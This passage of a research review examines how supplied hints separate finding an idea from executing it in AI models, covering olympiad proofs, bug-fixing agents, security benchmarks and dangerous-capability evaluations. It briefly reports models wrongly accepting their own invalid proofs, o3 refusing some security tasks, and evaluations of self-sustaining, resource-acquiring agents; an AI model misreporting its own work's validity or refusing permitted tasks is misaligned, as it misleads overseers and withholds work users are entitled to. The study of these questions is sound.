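LEAD gives the model no further information about the solution, but it uses far more computation. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini needed about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 460,000 for one move at a time. A failure with the full procedure therefore shows what a model can't do under particular conditions, and the model may succeed if the same work is organised differently.

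Notation can matter too. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, since models have less trouble with the numbered disks of the Tower of Hanoi, but they didn't test this. Raju and Netrapalli tested a similar idea on multiplication. When told to treat each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit, Gemini 2.5 Flash outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro given an ordinary prompt.

### Do current models still collapse?

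Studies from 2026 still find that newer models' accuracy collapses, though often at larger problem sizes. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, one of them the Tower of Hanoi, and reports that accuracy drops sharply as solutions get longer. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study by Pushkin and Abbé, ran at low reasoning effort, so its results probably understate what it can do.

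Raju and Netrapalli compared prompts with and without a procedure for arithmetic, but neither they nor Pushkin and Abbé did so for the puzzles. Their puzzle results show that models can fail to execute a strategy they are given, but not how much the strategy helped. Shojaee and colleagues measured that with models from early 2025. There appears to be no such comparison on these puzzles for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models could have very different limits, since the 2025 reasoning models tested on adding up words already had limits ranging from 120 words to more than 2,000.

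## In hard mathematics, is the obstacle finding the idea or completing the proof?

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, an olympiad problem has no standard method to look up. A model that doesn't solve one may have failed to find the idea, or may have found it but been unable to complete the proof.

Hasan and colleagues separated finding the idea from completing the proof by supplying the idea. They gave four models 57 olympiad-level problems, three times each, with and without a correct strategy sketch of at most 25 words. Thirty-five of the problems, a set called AOBench, come from competitions held in 2026. The other 22 come from IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a benchmark published in 2025. None are geometry problems, because models tend to turn those into calculations too long for people to check. Each run could use up to eight blocks of 200,000 tokens. Another model graded the proofs, and a panel of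 olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of 50 proofs.

Without a sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 138 of its 171 runs in the first block, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 91, GPT-5.4 completed 84 and Muse Spark 1.2 completed 56. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 in the first block and 168 within eight, while Opus completed 113 and 153. GPT-5.5 could therefore nearly always finish a proof once it had the idea, but Opus often needed more than one block.

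### What the sketch adds

On the 35 AOBench problems, the researchers also tried giving models a sketch that belonged to a different problem. These are the numbers of runs, out of 105, that produced a valid proof:

| Model | No sketch, one block | Another problem's sketch, one block | Correct sketch, one block | No sketch, three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24 | 13 | 48 | 34 |
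| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 38 | 81 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 | 41 | 73 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 77 | 104 | 93 |

Sketches from other problems didn't help any of the models, so the gain came from the content of the correct sketches. For every model, the correct sketch also helped more than tripling the computation did.

Dividing the first column by the third gives a rough chance of finding a workable strategy within one block. That chance is 0.50 for Muse, 0.51 for GPT-5.4, 0.62 for Opus and 0.80 for GPT-5.5. The chance of completing a supplied strategy is 0.46 for Muse, 0.77 for GPT-5.4, 0.70 for Opus and 0.99 for GPT-5.5. Finding the strategy is clearly the larger obstacle for the two GPT models, while the two obstacles are about equal for Muse and not far apart for Opus. These estimates are rough because they average over problems of very different difficulty.

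The sketch seems to have made much less difference on the 22 older problems. After subtracting the AOBench counts from the totals, GPT-5.5 has about 55 proofs in 66 runs without the sketch and 58 with it, while Opus has about 46 without it and 40 with it. The counts come from different sets of runs, so small differences mean little. The models apparently found most of the ideas they could use on these problems by themselves, perhaps because some of the problems were in their training data.

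The sketch was most valuable to runs that were stuck. The researchers took AOBench runs that still had no valid proof after three blocks and continued them for one more, either without help or with the sketch added at that point:

| Model | Stuck runs | Completed without help | Completed with the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 71 | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 8 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 3 | 20 |
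| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

In many of these runs, the model was evidently missing an idea it could have used. But 28 of the 48 stuck Opus runs failed even with the sketch, at least within one block, so Opus often faced both obstacles on the same problem.

A 25-word sketch can contain a good deal of mathematics. One problem is to determine whether there is a sequence of positive integers in which, from some point on, each term equals the product of all earlier terms divided by their sum. The sketch for it was to consider the running total, show that each total divides the cube of the one before, and track how many times each prime divides the totals. GPT-5.5 still had to prove the divisibility, work through several cases for each prime, and conclude that the total would eventually stop changing, which is impossible because every new term adds to it. But the sketch already contained the central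 step, so "finding the idea" here includes working out the outline of the proof.

### How finding and finishing combine over time

Within a single block, a run without an idea and a run halfway through a good proof both count as failures. To tell them apart, Hasan and colleagues extend the simple rule that success is the chance of finding a strategy times the chance of completing it. Their model follows a run over several blocks:

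s(K) = Σ p(k) × ε(K − k + 1), summed over k = 1 to K

Here s(K) is the chance that the run produces a proof within K blocks, and p(k) is the chance that it first finds a workable strategy in block k. The run then has K − k + 1 blocks for the proof, counting block k, and ε is the chance that it completes the proof in that time.

Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of finding the strategy in each block until it succeeds. Then p(1) is 0.2 and p(2) is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Suppose it completes half of its proofs in the block where it finds the strategy and all of them by the end of the next, so ε(1) is 0.5 and ε(2) is 1. A run of two blocks then succeeds with probability

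s(2) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.28

A run of one block succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The chance that at least one of two such runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The single long run does better because it can finish a proof it began in the first block.

The advantage depends on how much the extra time helps with finishing:

| Chance of finishing in one block, and in two | One run of two blocks | Two runs of one block |
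|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

In the last row, an AI that doesn't finish in its first block never will, so starting over is slightly better. When ideas are very rare and extra time does help, a single long run is better in the model, because splitting the budget barely raises the chance of finding the idea and leaves less time to use it.

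To test whether this division has predictive value, the researchers estimated both chances from one-block attempts and runs with the sketch, then predicted how many long unaided runs would succeed. They compared this with a simpler prediction that treats every block as a fresh attempt. For Opus, the prediction using both chances was typically off by 2.9 of the 171 runs, and the simpler one by 7.2. For GPT-5.5, the simpler prediction was slightly better, typically off by 2.4 runs compared with 3.7, as expected for a model that usually finishes a proof as soon as it has the idea.

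The same pattern appeared within Opus's results. On the 28 problems where at least one of its runs with the sketch didn't finish in one block, the basic version of the full model cut the error from 5.5 runs to 1.9. On the other 29, it didn't reduce the error. This is good evidence that finding the idea and completing the proof are separable enough to measure, but it doesn't show that a model works in two stages.

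### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that a supplied strategy is as easy to complete as one the model finds itself, that it doesn't matter when the strategy arrives, and that the chance of finding a strategy stays constant from block to block. All three assumptions hold fairly well for the GPT models and Opus.

Muse violates the second assumption, since it completed only half as many proofs when the sketch came late. Its chance of finding a strategy also seems to fall over time. In the best fit, each further block multiplies the probability of a first discovery by an extra factor of 0.69, compared with 0.97 to 1 for the other models. A long unproductive attempt may make Muse less able to find a new idea or use one it gets.

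Muse's results also depended on how much computation it was told it would have. It succeeded in the first block 27.0 percent of the time when a run had one block and 34.8 percent when it had two. Hasan and colleagues used the one-block runs to predict how often at least one of four two-block runs would succeed. They predicted 78.5 successes in 171 trials and observed 93, and correcting for the difference in first-block success rates removed nearly all of the error. Being told it has more time may lead Muse to put in more effort, but the researchers did not test this separately.

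Some runs stopped early because the model wrongly accepted its own proof. After at least ten rounds of revision, a run could end if the model found no gap in its proof twice in a row. Muse stopped this way without ever having produced a valid proof in 38 of 171 unaided runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 22. With the sketch, this happened in 27 runs for Muse and 7 for GPT-5.4. These runs still had time to look for another idea or repair the proof. Their main obstacle may have been checking the proof, which the division between finding the idea and completing the proof leaves out.

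### Can a model solve every step and still fail?

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces OracleLadder, a test for composition gaps, where a model can solve each step of a problem but not the whole problem. GPT-5.4 wrote a fixed roadmap of intermediate goals for each of 354 competition-style problems. Six models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, tried each problem without help, with the roadmap, and with both the roadmap and the answers to its steps. They also tried each step on its own.

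In one problem, Josef makes a 60-kilometre journey in an hour and a half, first by train at 50 kilometres an hour and then by bicycle. His cycling distance and speed are both whole numbers, and the solver must find how long he cycled. A roadmap could consist of writing an equation for the total time, factoring it and listing its whole-number solutions. The researchers normally withhold the last step, which here is working out the cycling times, because it would give away the answer.

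Each model had eight attempts at each level of help, and one correct attempt was enough. Three controls used another problem's roadmap, general advice to break the problem into parts, or the correct roadmap with wrong answers to the steps. These are the numbers of problems, out of 354, that four of the models solved:

| Help | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
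| None | 76 | 52 | 143 | 161 |
| Another problem's roadmap | 56 | 48 | 140 | 163 |
| General advice | 72 | 60 | 152 | 164 |
| Correct roadmap | 107 | 94 | 169 | 183 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong answers | 103 | 73 | 160 | 187 |
| Correct roadmap, correct answers | 121 | 100 | 163 | 194 |

The correct roadmap helped every model, while the unrelated roadmap and the general advice helped little or not at all. For the two strongest models, it hardly mattered whether the answers to the steps were right, wrong or missing. The roadmap helped them mainly by showing which intermediate results to work toward, much as a sketch helped the olympiad models.

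Most of the problems that a model couldn't solve alone stayed unsolved, however. Wang and colleagues classify the results by whether the model can solve every tested step alone and what help it needs for the whole problem:

| Solves every step alone? | What it takes to solve the whole problem | Category | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No help | Solved directly | 52 | 143 | 161 |
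| Yes | The roadmap | Roadmap gap | 38 | 25 | 33 |
| Yes | The roadmap and answers | Step-execution gap | 21 | 6 | 14 |
| Yes | Nothing tested was enough | Composition gap | 171 | 125 | 118 |
| No | The roadmap, with or without answers | Missing-step gap | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| No | Nothing tested was enough | Capability gap | 57 | 46 | 22 |

The composition gap is the largest category of failure for all six models, at 33 to 48 percent of the problems. Excluding cases that GPT-5.5 flagged as probable grading errors lowers the range to 24 to 37 percent. On its face, this suggests that the models have more trouble combining known steps than finding the approach or carrying out the steps.

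### How the choice of problems shapes the composition gap

The selection of problems explains much of this result. The researchers began with 2,000 problems, and GPT-5.4 wrote valid roadmaps for 1,024 of them. From those, they kept only problems with at least two tested steps where Qwen3-8B-Base had solved every tested step at least once but had failed the full problem in all eight attempts.

A failure counts towards the capability gap only if the model fails a step given on its own, and this selection removed most of the steps that a fairly weak model couldn't do. The six models therefore solved 87 to 95 percent of the remaining steps, so when they failed a whole problem, the failure usually had to be counted in the composition gap.

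Wang and colleagues show this themselves by dropping the requirement that the model can solve the steps. They tested Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning switched off, on problems it had failed in four attempts. None of the 35 MATH-500 problems and one of the 38 AIME problems then fell into the composition gap. The model failed 13 of the MATH-500 problems and 20 of the AIME problems at every level of help, but it also failed at least one step in nearly all of them, and those counted as capability gaps. These roadmaps had about five tested steps instead of two, and the model could solve only 29 percent of the MATH-500 steps and 38 percent of the AIME steps alone.

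A more detailed roadmap can change how a failure is classified even when the model's performance on the whole problem stays the same. The researchers had a second model, Inkling, write new roadmaps for 39 of the original problems. gpt-oss-20b had solved every step of 35 of the original roadmaps but only two of the new ones, which had about three times as many steps. As a result, 11 problems moved from the composition gap to the capability gap, although the model did not solve them with any level of help under either roadmap. A short roadmap can leave difficult work between its steps, and the test then counts failure at that work as a composition failure.

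### What the audit found

Two of the researchers read 100 of the problems that one of their trained models had failed at every level of help. They put each problem in one category:

| Main fault | Problems |
|---|---|
| The roadmap left out a necessary step | 50 |
| The reference answer was faulty or ambiguous | 26 |
| The model failed to combine sufficient steps | 18 |
| The problem was beyond the model | 5 |
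| A step made no sense by itself | 1 |

The two agreed on 67 problems. Where they disagreed, a fixed rule usually assigned the failure to the roadmap or the reference answer, so the figure of 18 may be too low. If this sample is typical, genuine composition failures make up about 10 percent of all 354 problems for this model, rather than the 47 percent in its composition gap.

When the researchers repeated the test with the same model, it solved 11 of those 18 problems at least once. They later gave Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b the 18 problems, with the roadmap and all the answers, and graded the replies by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 at least once and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the problems had faulty reference answers, so the automatic grader could have rejected correct solutions. Qwen3-8B is a different model from the one in the audit, so its success doesn't prove that the original failures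 were mislabelled, but it does show that the supplied steps were usually enough for a model of the same size.

One case remains convincing. Qwen3-8B solved each of the two steps of an area problem in all eight attempts. When given both answers, it still got the area wrong all eight times, while gpt-oss-20b got it right six times. Composition gaps do occur, but this study provides little evidence of how common they are. The estimate of 24 to 37 percent excludes only suspected grading errors and still includes incomplete roadmaps, the most common fault in the audit. The automatic review behind the estimate also checked 20 reference answers that human reviewers had found faulty, and flagged only 6.

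### Are easier problems limited by execution?

For smaller models on easier mathematics, the main obstacle seems to be carrying out the steps correctly. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), Qin, Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH-500, where solutions average three or four steps. They collected 64 solutions to each problem. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each solution contained all the essential steps of the reference solution and, if so, whether the Qwen model had carried them out correctly.

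Even the smallest model included the right steps for most problems. The chance of carrying out the steps correctly rose much more steeply with model size than the chance of including them. The models sometimes made elementary mistakes, and trivial differences in wording could affect the result. In one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of a correct answer depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block".

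The study gave the models no hints, so it shows less directly what they needed. A solution receives credit for its plan only after the model has written all the steps, so the credit doesn't show that the model had a plan from the start. An early mistake could also stop a model from reaching later steps it would have known to take. But the conclusion is plausible for this kind of problem, since most MATH-500 problems have one fairly standard approach. Qin and colleagues expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions.

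They then trained the models with reinforcement learning and compared solutions from before and after. Training mostly improved execution and had a smaller effect on planning. It substantially reduced elementary mathematical errors and basic logical slips, but not errors in high-school mathematics. It also made the 1.5-billion-parameter model much less sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token.

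The gains came mainly on problems this model could already solve some of the time. Its success rate rose most, by around 35 percentage points, on test problems it had solved in about 60 percent of attempts. Training did not enable it to solve any test problem it had failed in all 64 earlier attempts, a limit the researchers call a "coverage wall".

The coverage wall may not apply to larger models or other training data. In an artificial task that Qin and colleagues designed to imitate planning and execution, reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and four times as much training data greatly increased the effect. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rewards for correct answers. The number of problems it solved without help in at least one of eight attempts rose from 76 to 106, while the share of steps it could solve alone stayed at about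 92 percent. This increase is consistent with the coverage wall, because a model that becomes more reliable on problems it rarely solved is also more likely to solve them within eight attempts.

### Why can a correct hint fail?

In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish how often a strategy appears in correct solutions from whether a particular model benefits from being given it. They call the second property executability and measure it as how likely the model is to answer correctly when given the strategy.

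One study collected 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. From each solution, the researchers extracted a few general strategies, such as looking for symmetry or splitting the problem into cases, and gave them one at a time to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Strategies that were common in correct solutions were not always the most helpful. Advice to set up coordinates or consider cases often worked better when it came from a model's solution, while advice to use similar triangles or prime factors worked better when it came from a person's.

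In one example, a person's structural strategy and a model's procedural strategy each failed alone but worked when combined. A researcher who had tried only one of them would have classified the result as a capability failure.

The benefit of these general hints was small, even when the researchers chose them to suit the model. These are the average results on the 30 problems of AIME 2025:

| Help | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
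|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Strategies from human solutions | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Strategies from model solutions | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| Strategies selected for the model | 74.0% | 74.7% |

A gain of 3.3 points is one extra problem solved. The word "executability" may also overstate what the experiment measured, because the score depends only on the final answer. A strategy can score poorly because the model tried it and got stuck, because it was too vague to help, or because the model ignored it. For the stronger olympiad models with their more detailed sketches, the choice between two correct strategies made only a modest difference.

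Models can also fail to build on another model's partial solution. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) call the ability to use such help guidability, and they tested it in ten models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they chose problems it had solved in at most one of eight attempts. They started its reasoning with the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of a stronger model's reasoning and let it continue.

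On mathematics problems that all ten models found this hard, no model solved more than 9.2 percent. The models solved 20 to 35 percent when each received its own set of hard problems, so the lower figure is partly due to selecting the very hardest ones. Models didn't do better with help from the model whose solutions they had been trained on, either.

Some of these successes could have happened without the help, because a model that solved a problem once in eight attempts might well solve it again about 12 percent of the time. In programming, success rates reached 47 percent, but most of the inserted reasoning already contained the answer.

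The low rates in mathematics are also weak evidence that these models could not use a good idea. The first 20 percent of a long reasoning text may contain false starts and no useful idea, whereas a sketch taken from a finished proof contains only what matters. It may also make a difference that the models had to continue text that appeared to be their own thinking, rather than receiving a sketch as advice along with the problem.

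Another test by Li and Goyal shows that inserted reasoning can confuse even strong models. They took problems that a model could solve and interrupted its reasoning with the start of its reasoning about an unrelated question. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks, recovered in only 33 percent of cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98 percent. Difficulty with inserted reasoning is therefore partly separate from mathematical ability.

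### How strength, difficulty and help change the answer

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they test different models on different problems. When the approach is fairly standard, even a small model can usually name the steps, and most of its failures come from mistakes in carrying them out. Olympiad problems are hard largely because the approach isn't obvious, so a model needs ideas that it can't just recall. As models become more reliable at completing proofs, a growing share of their remaining failures comes from not finding those ideas. GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. With a sketch, it completed all but one of its 105 one-block runs on the newest problems, so nearly all of its unaided failures there came from not finding a workable strategy in time.

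A model's overall strength doesn't alone determine whether its obstacle is finding the idea or completing the proof. Opus did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on AOBench without a sketch, but GPT-5.4 completed more proofs when given one. Opus also gained far more from extra time with the sketch than GPT-5.5 did, so a short time limit makes some of Opus's unfinished proofs look like a lack of ability.

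The kind of help matters more than its length. Twenty-five words naming the central steps of a proof nearly doubled GPT-5.4's successes, while general strategies raised smaller models' AIME scores by only a few points. A more detailed roadmap doesn't necessarily help more, either. When Wang and colleagues compared two-step roadmaps with roadmaps of about eight steps on the same 33 problems, gpt-oss-20b solved 11 with the short ones and 10 with the long ones.

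Help that does part of the work can have a much larger effect. In a small trial with 10 programming problems, the same researchers gave Qwen3-8B a plan listing the functions each program needed, and then working code for those functions. Its success rate rose from 6 percent without help to 41 percent with the plan and 89 percent with the code. The plan mostly tests whether the model lacked an approach. The code also does much of the model's work for it, so the second increase shows that writing the functions was a separate obstacle.

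## How much help do agents need on open-ended tasks, and does success with help count as ability?

An agent is a model that works on a task by running commands and reacting to the results. Unlike a model given an olympiad problem, an agent may get only a broad goal, such as keeping a piece of software working, so it has to find out what is wrong before it can fix anything. Most tests of agents skip this step by describing the problem in the prompt, but some score it separately.

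### Finding bugs and fixing them

In *SWE-sweep* (2026), Lieret, Ma and colleagues gave agents 100 software projects and asked them to find and fix all the bugs. The projects contained 4,068 known bugs, which the projects' developers later fixed, but the agents got no information about them. A repair counted if it passed hidden tests for the bug and didn't break the project's existing tests. The best of the seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7 percent of the known bugs.

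On 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs, the researchers also ran what amounts to a hint ladder. These are the results for Sol and for Luna, a much cheaper model from the same family:

| What the agent received | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| The names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| The lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| The lines to change, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
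| Users' reports of the bugs | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| The reports and the lines | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| The reports and the lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Sol fixed 75.3% of the bugs when it had the users' reports, so it rarely failed for lack of skill at writing repairs. It fixed only 4.8% unaided, which suggests that without help it recognised about one in sixteen of the bugs it could fix. That estimate depends on the usual assumptions of hint experiments, and a user's report may reveal part of the solution by suggesting a cause.

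Knowing which lines to change helped agents far less than having a description of the bug, since they still had to work out what was wrong with those lines. Agents that already had the description gained little from also being told the lines. The agents' behaviour also suggests that they could read faulty code without recognising the fault. By its 140th action, Sol had read 18.5 percent of the files that needed changes, but it had fixed all the known bugs in only 1.7 percent of them.

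Luna's main difficulty with reported bugs was apparently handling many of them at once. Its 36.8 percent with the reports looks like a capability failure, but it did almost as well as Sol when it also had the lines and a separate run for each bug. Separate runs also allow more computation and make the scoring more forgiving. If a shared run breaks one of the project's existing features, none of its repairs count, whereas a separate run can lose only one.

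The unaided scores probably understate how many real bugs the agents found, because an agent gets no credit for fixing a bug that nobody had reported. The agents may also have stopped too early. Sol averaged 233 steps per project, although the limit was 1,000. More attempts help to a limited degree. On the five projects with the most bugs, Luna fixed 1.6 percent of the bugs in one run and 3.5 percent after ten successive runs.

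The low scores are unlikely to come from bugs that nobody could recognise. Lieret and colleagues kept a bug only if three models all judged that the project itself contained enough information to recognise it. They then had four people check 50 of the remaining bugs, and three of the four agreed with the models in 98 percent of cases.

### Does an agent with a bug report need to know where to look?

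Most software benchmarks give the agent a bug report from the start. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) tested how much it then helps to know where the bug is. They gave Luna 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and added correct information taken from the developers' repairs. They repeated the test after removing clues to the bug's location from the reports.

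| Added to the report | Solved with the original reports | Solved without the location clues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| The right file | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| The right function or class | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| The cause of the bug | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| The right function or class, and the cause | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Giving agents the location added at most 4.6 points, even when the report contained few clues to it. Agents with ordinary reports seldom needed this help. In 89 to 99 percent of unaided runs across three models and two benchmarks, they opened a file that the developers had changed.

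Explaining the cause to agents helped somewhat more than telling them the location. A model that had seen the correct repair wrote these explanations, so they may hint at the solution, although the model was told not to do this. The researchers also ran each task only once per condition, so the smallest differences are unreliable.

Luna solved 50.2 percent of 221 harder bugs when given the report alone, and 52.9 percent when also given the location and cause. Repairs for these bugs changed about four files on average. Finding the fault or its cause was evidently not the main obstacle. The agent may have had trouble designing a repair across several files, or it may have needed information that none of these hints supplied.

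Shi and colleagues also tested six automated tools that suggest where a bug might be. In 17 of 18 comparisons, agents given these suggestions fixed slightly fewer bugs than agents without them. The tools tended to be right about bugs the agents could already fix, and their wrong suggestions could mislead the agents. A hint taken from a known solution may therefore show what an agent lacks, but not that an automated system could supply it.

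### Finding, exploiting and patching security flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides security work into three tasks. It uses 40 real flaws in 25 software systems, and organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. In the Detect task, the agent has to find a flaw and demonstrate that it is real. In the Exploit task, it gets a full report of a particular flaw and has to demonstrate that flaw. In the Patch task, it gets details of the flaw and has to remove it without breaking the system.

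The researchers tested eight agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it. The table shows how often four of them succeeded within three attempts:

| Model and software | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in OpenAI's Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 in the researchers' own software | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
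| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' own software | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

All eight agents were much worse at finding flaws than at dealing with flaws they had been told about. The exact gap is uncertain because 12.5 percent is only five flaws, and an agent that finds a real flaw missing from the benchmark may get no credit for it. The models also date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

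The scores also depend on the software the model runs in. o3 patched 90 percent of the flaws with Codex CLI but only 35 percent with the researchers' simpler software. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI's tools for editing code may explain this. Someone who tested o3 only with the simpler software might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't repair most of these flaws. Refusals can also look like inability, and o3 refused 14.1 percent of the time in Codex CLI.

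Agents received either no information, the general category of the weakness, the category and the report's title, or the full report. They did better with more information. The category alone raised the total value of the flaws found by all eight agents from $9,700 to $18,705. A few large rewards could account for much of that increase, so the agents didn't necessarily find twice as many flaws.

There are fewer than 1,000 such categories, so Zhang and colleagues compare this hint to using more computation, since an agent could in principle try every category. That might take hundreds of times as much computation, but nobody would have to know the right category in advance. This works best where the agent can check whether it has succeeded. With an ordinary software bug, the agent may first have to decide what the correct behaviour would be.

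### Counting expert help in bits

Counting bits of information puts very different kinds of help on a single scale. Choosing between two options takes one bit, and choosing among N options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) measures in bits how much expert help an agent needs to finish a task. In one version of the method, the agent proposes several next steps and an expert picks the best. Picking one of eight proposals counts as 3 bits of help, so an agent that needs the expert to do this five times receives 15 bits. If only one proposal would have worked each time and the agent was equally likely to choose any of them, its chance of making the same five choices alone would be 1 in 2¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000.

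This measure can distinguish an agent that needs one small correction from an agent that needs an expert throughout, although both would score zero without help. The study tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models, partly on tasks an AI system might need to perform to acquire resources and keep itself running. Its researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

The number of bits is a poor estimate of an agent's chance of succeeding alone. Højmark and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the expert-choice method severely underestimated true success rates. This can happen when several proposals would have worked. If four of eight proposals were good enough, the agent needed only one bit of help at that point, but the method counts three.

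Google's 2024 report on its Gemma 2 models also counted expert bits, but the measure does not seem to have become standard. The software and security tests above instead give information chosen in advance. This makes it easier to give every model the same help, and no expert has to follow each run. It also makes clear what kind of help each model received, whereas a count of 15 bits could represent a single crucial idea or a series of small corrections.

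### Games without instructions

Unlike an agent asked to find bugs, a player of the games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is not told the goal or the rules. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to work out from the results how the game works and how to win. People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

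The games test whether an agent can explore, build a model of the rules, set a goal, and plan and carry out its moves. The first three are close to recognition and formulation, and the last is mostly strategy discovery and execution. A single score covers all four, so a low score doesn't show where the agent failed.

The score also depends on speed. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, gives the formula for one game:

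score = Σ w × min(1.15, (h/a)²) / Σ w

Here h is the number of actions a first-time human player needed for a level, and a is the number the agent needed. The weight w is the level's number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. The sum in the numerator covers only the levels the agent completed, while the sum in the denominator covers all levels. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of completed levels, as *VISTA* (2026) also explains.

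In a game with six levels, an agent that completes the first four as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48 percent. An agent that completes all six but takes 45 percent more actions than a person also scores 48 percent, because 1/1.45² is 0.48. The first agent may have failed to understand something in level five, but the second understood enough to finish the game. Even a score below 1 percent could in principle come from an agent that finishes every level but takes more than ten times as many actions as a person.

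The software around a model can also affect its score. Suppose a model scores 70 percent with a standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to it. The model may still have completed every game with the standard setup, because an agent that completes every level but takes 19 percent more actions than a person scores about 70 percent.

How to interpret the gap would also depend on what the adapted setup supplied. If the setup told the model the rules or goals, the gap would be evidence of a recognition failure. But the setup might only help the model keep track of earlier moves, read the grid or use tools. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions, so such help could raise the score without giving the model any information about the games.

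One experiment suggests that a task's format matters a great deal. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules, and it needed about as many steps as people did (a median of 24, compared with 23). It could therefore discover hidden rules and goals in these games when it didn't have to read a grid. However, some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relations that text can't fully reproduce, so the text versions may have been easier in other ways too.

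A more direct test of recognition is to give agents the rules and change nothing else. *DiG-bench* includes this comparison for a game that agents didn't beat even with the rules, so discovering the rules can't have been the only obstacle in that game.

### When does a model have an ability?

Whether any of these assisted successes show an ability depends partly on what an ability is. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts a traditional idea in philosophy, that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. In the paper's version, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds when it "tries" under at least some background conditions, such as a particular prompt wording or the software around the model.

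A model counts as "trying" in this sense if its output is best explained as directed at the task, whether or not it has intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose testing this by changing the input. If the model is trying to add two numbers, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to any question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so its answer is no evidence that it can add.

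This account explains why some failures are weak evidence of inability. o3's refusals in the security tests are not evidence that it couldn't do those tasks, because it didn't attempt them. A failure with one prompt is also weak evidence if a different prompt would have worked.

The account also suggests a way to classify hints. Some instructions can stay the same for every task, such as telling a model to list the conditions a request depends on. It is natural to treat these as background conditions, so reliable success with them shows that the model has the ability. A report that describes a particular bug is different, because its author already knows about the bug. Sol's 75.3 percent with such reports is therefore strong evidence that it can fix reported bugs, but almost no evidence that it can find unreported ones.

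One could apply the same test to an agent by giving it a report of a bug that someone has already fixed. An agent that checks the code should notice that nothing is wrong. If the agent changes the code anyway, it is probably just following the report.

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. For example, a model behind a perfect content filter may be able to write something harmful, but the deployed system cannot output it. Similarly, a model that notices hidden conditions only when told to list them may have the general ability to notice them, but it would lack that ability in a product that leaves the instruction out.

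### Removing an obstacle or supplying the answer

Psychologists and linguists draw a related distinction between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they do). Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies it to machines, mainly image-recognition systems.

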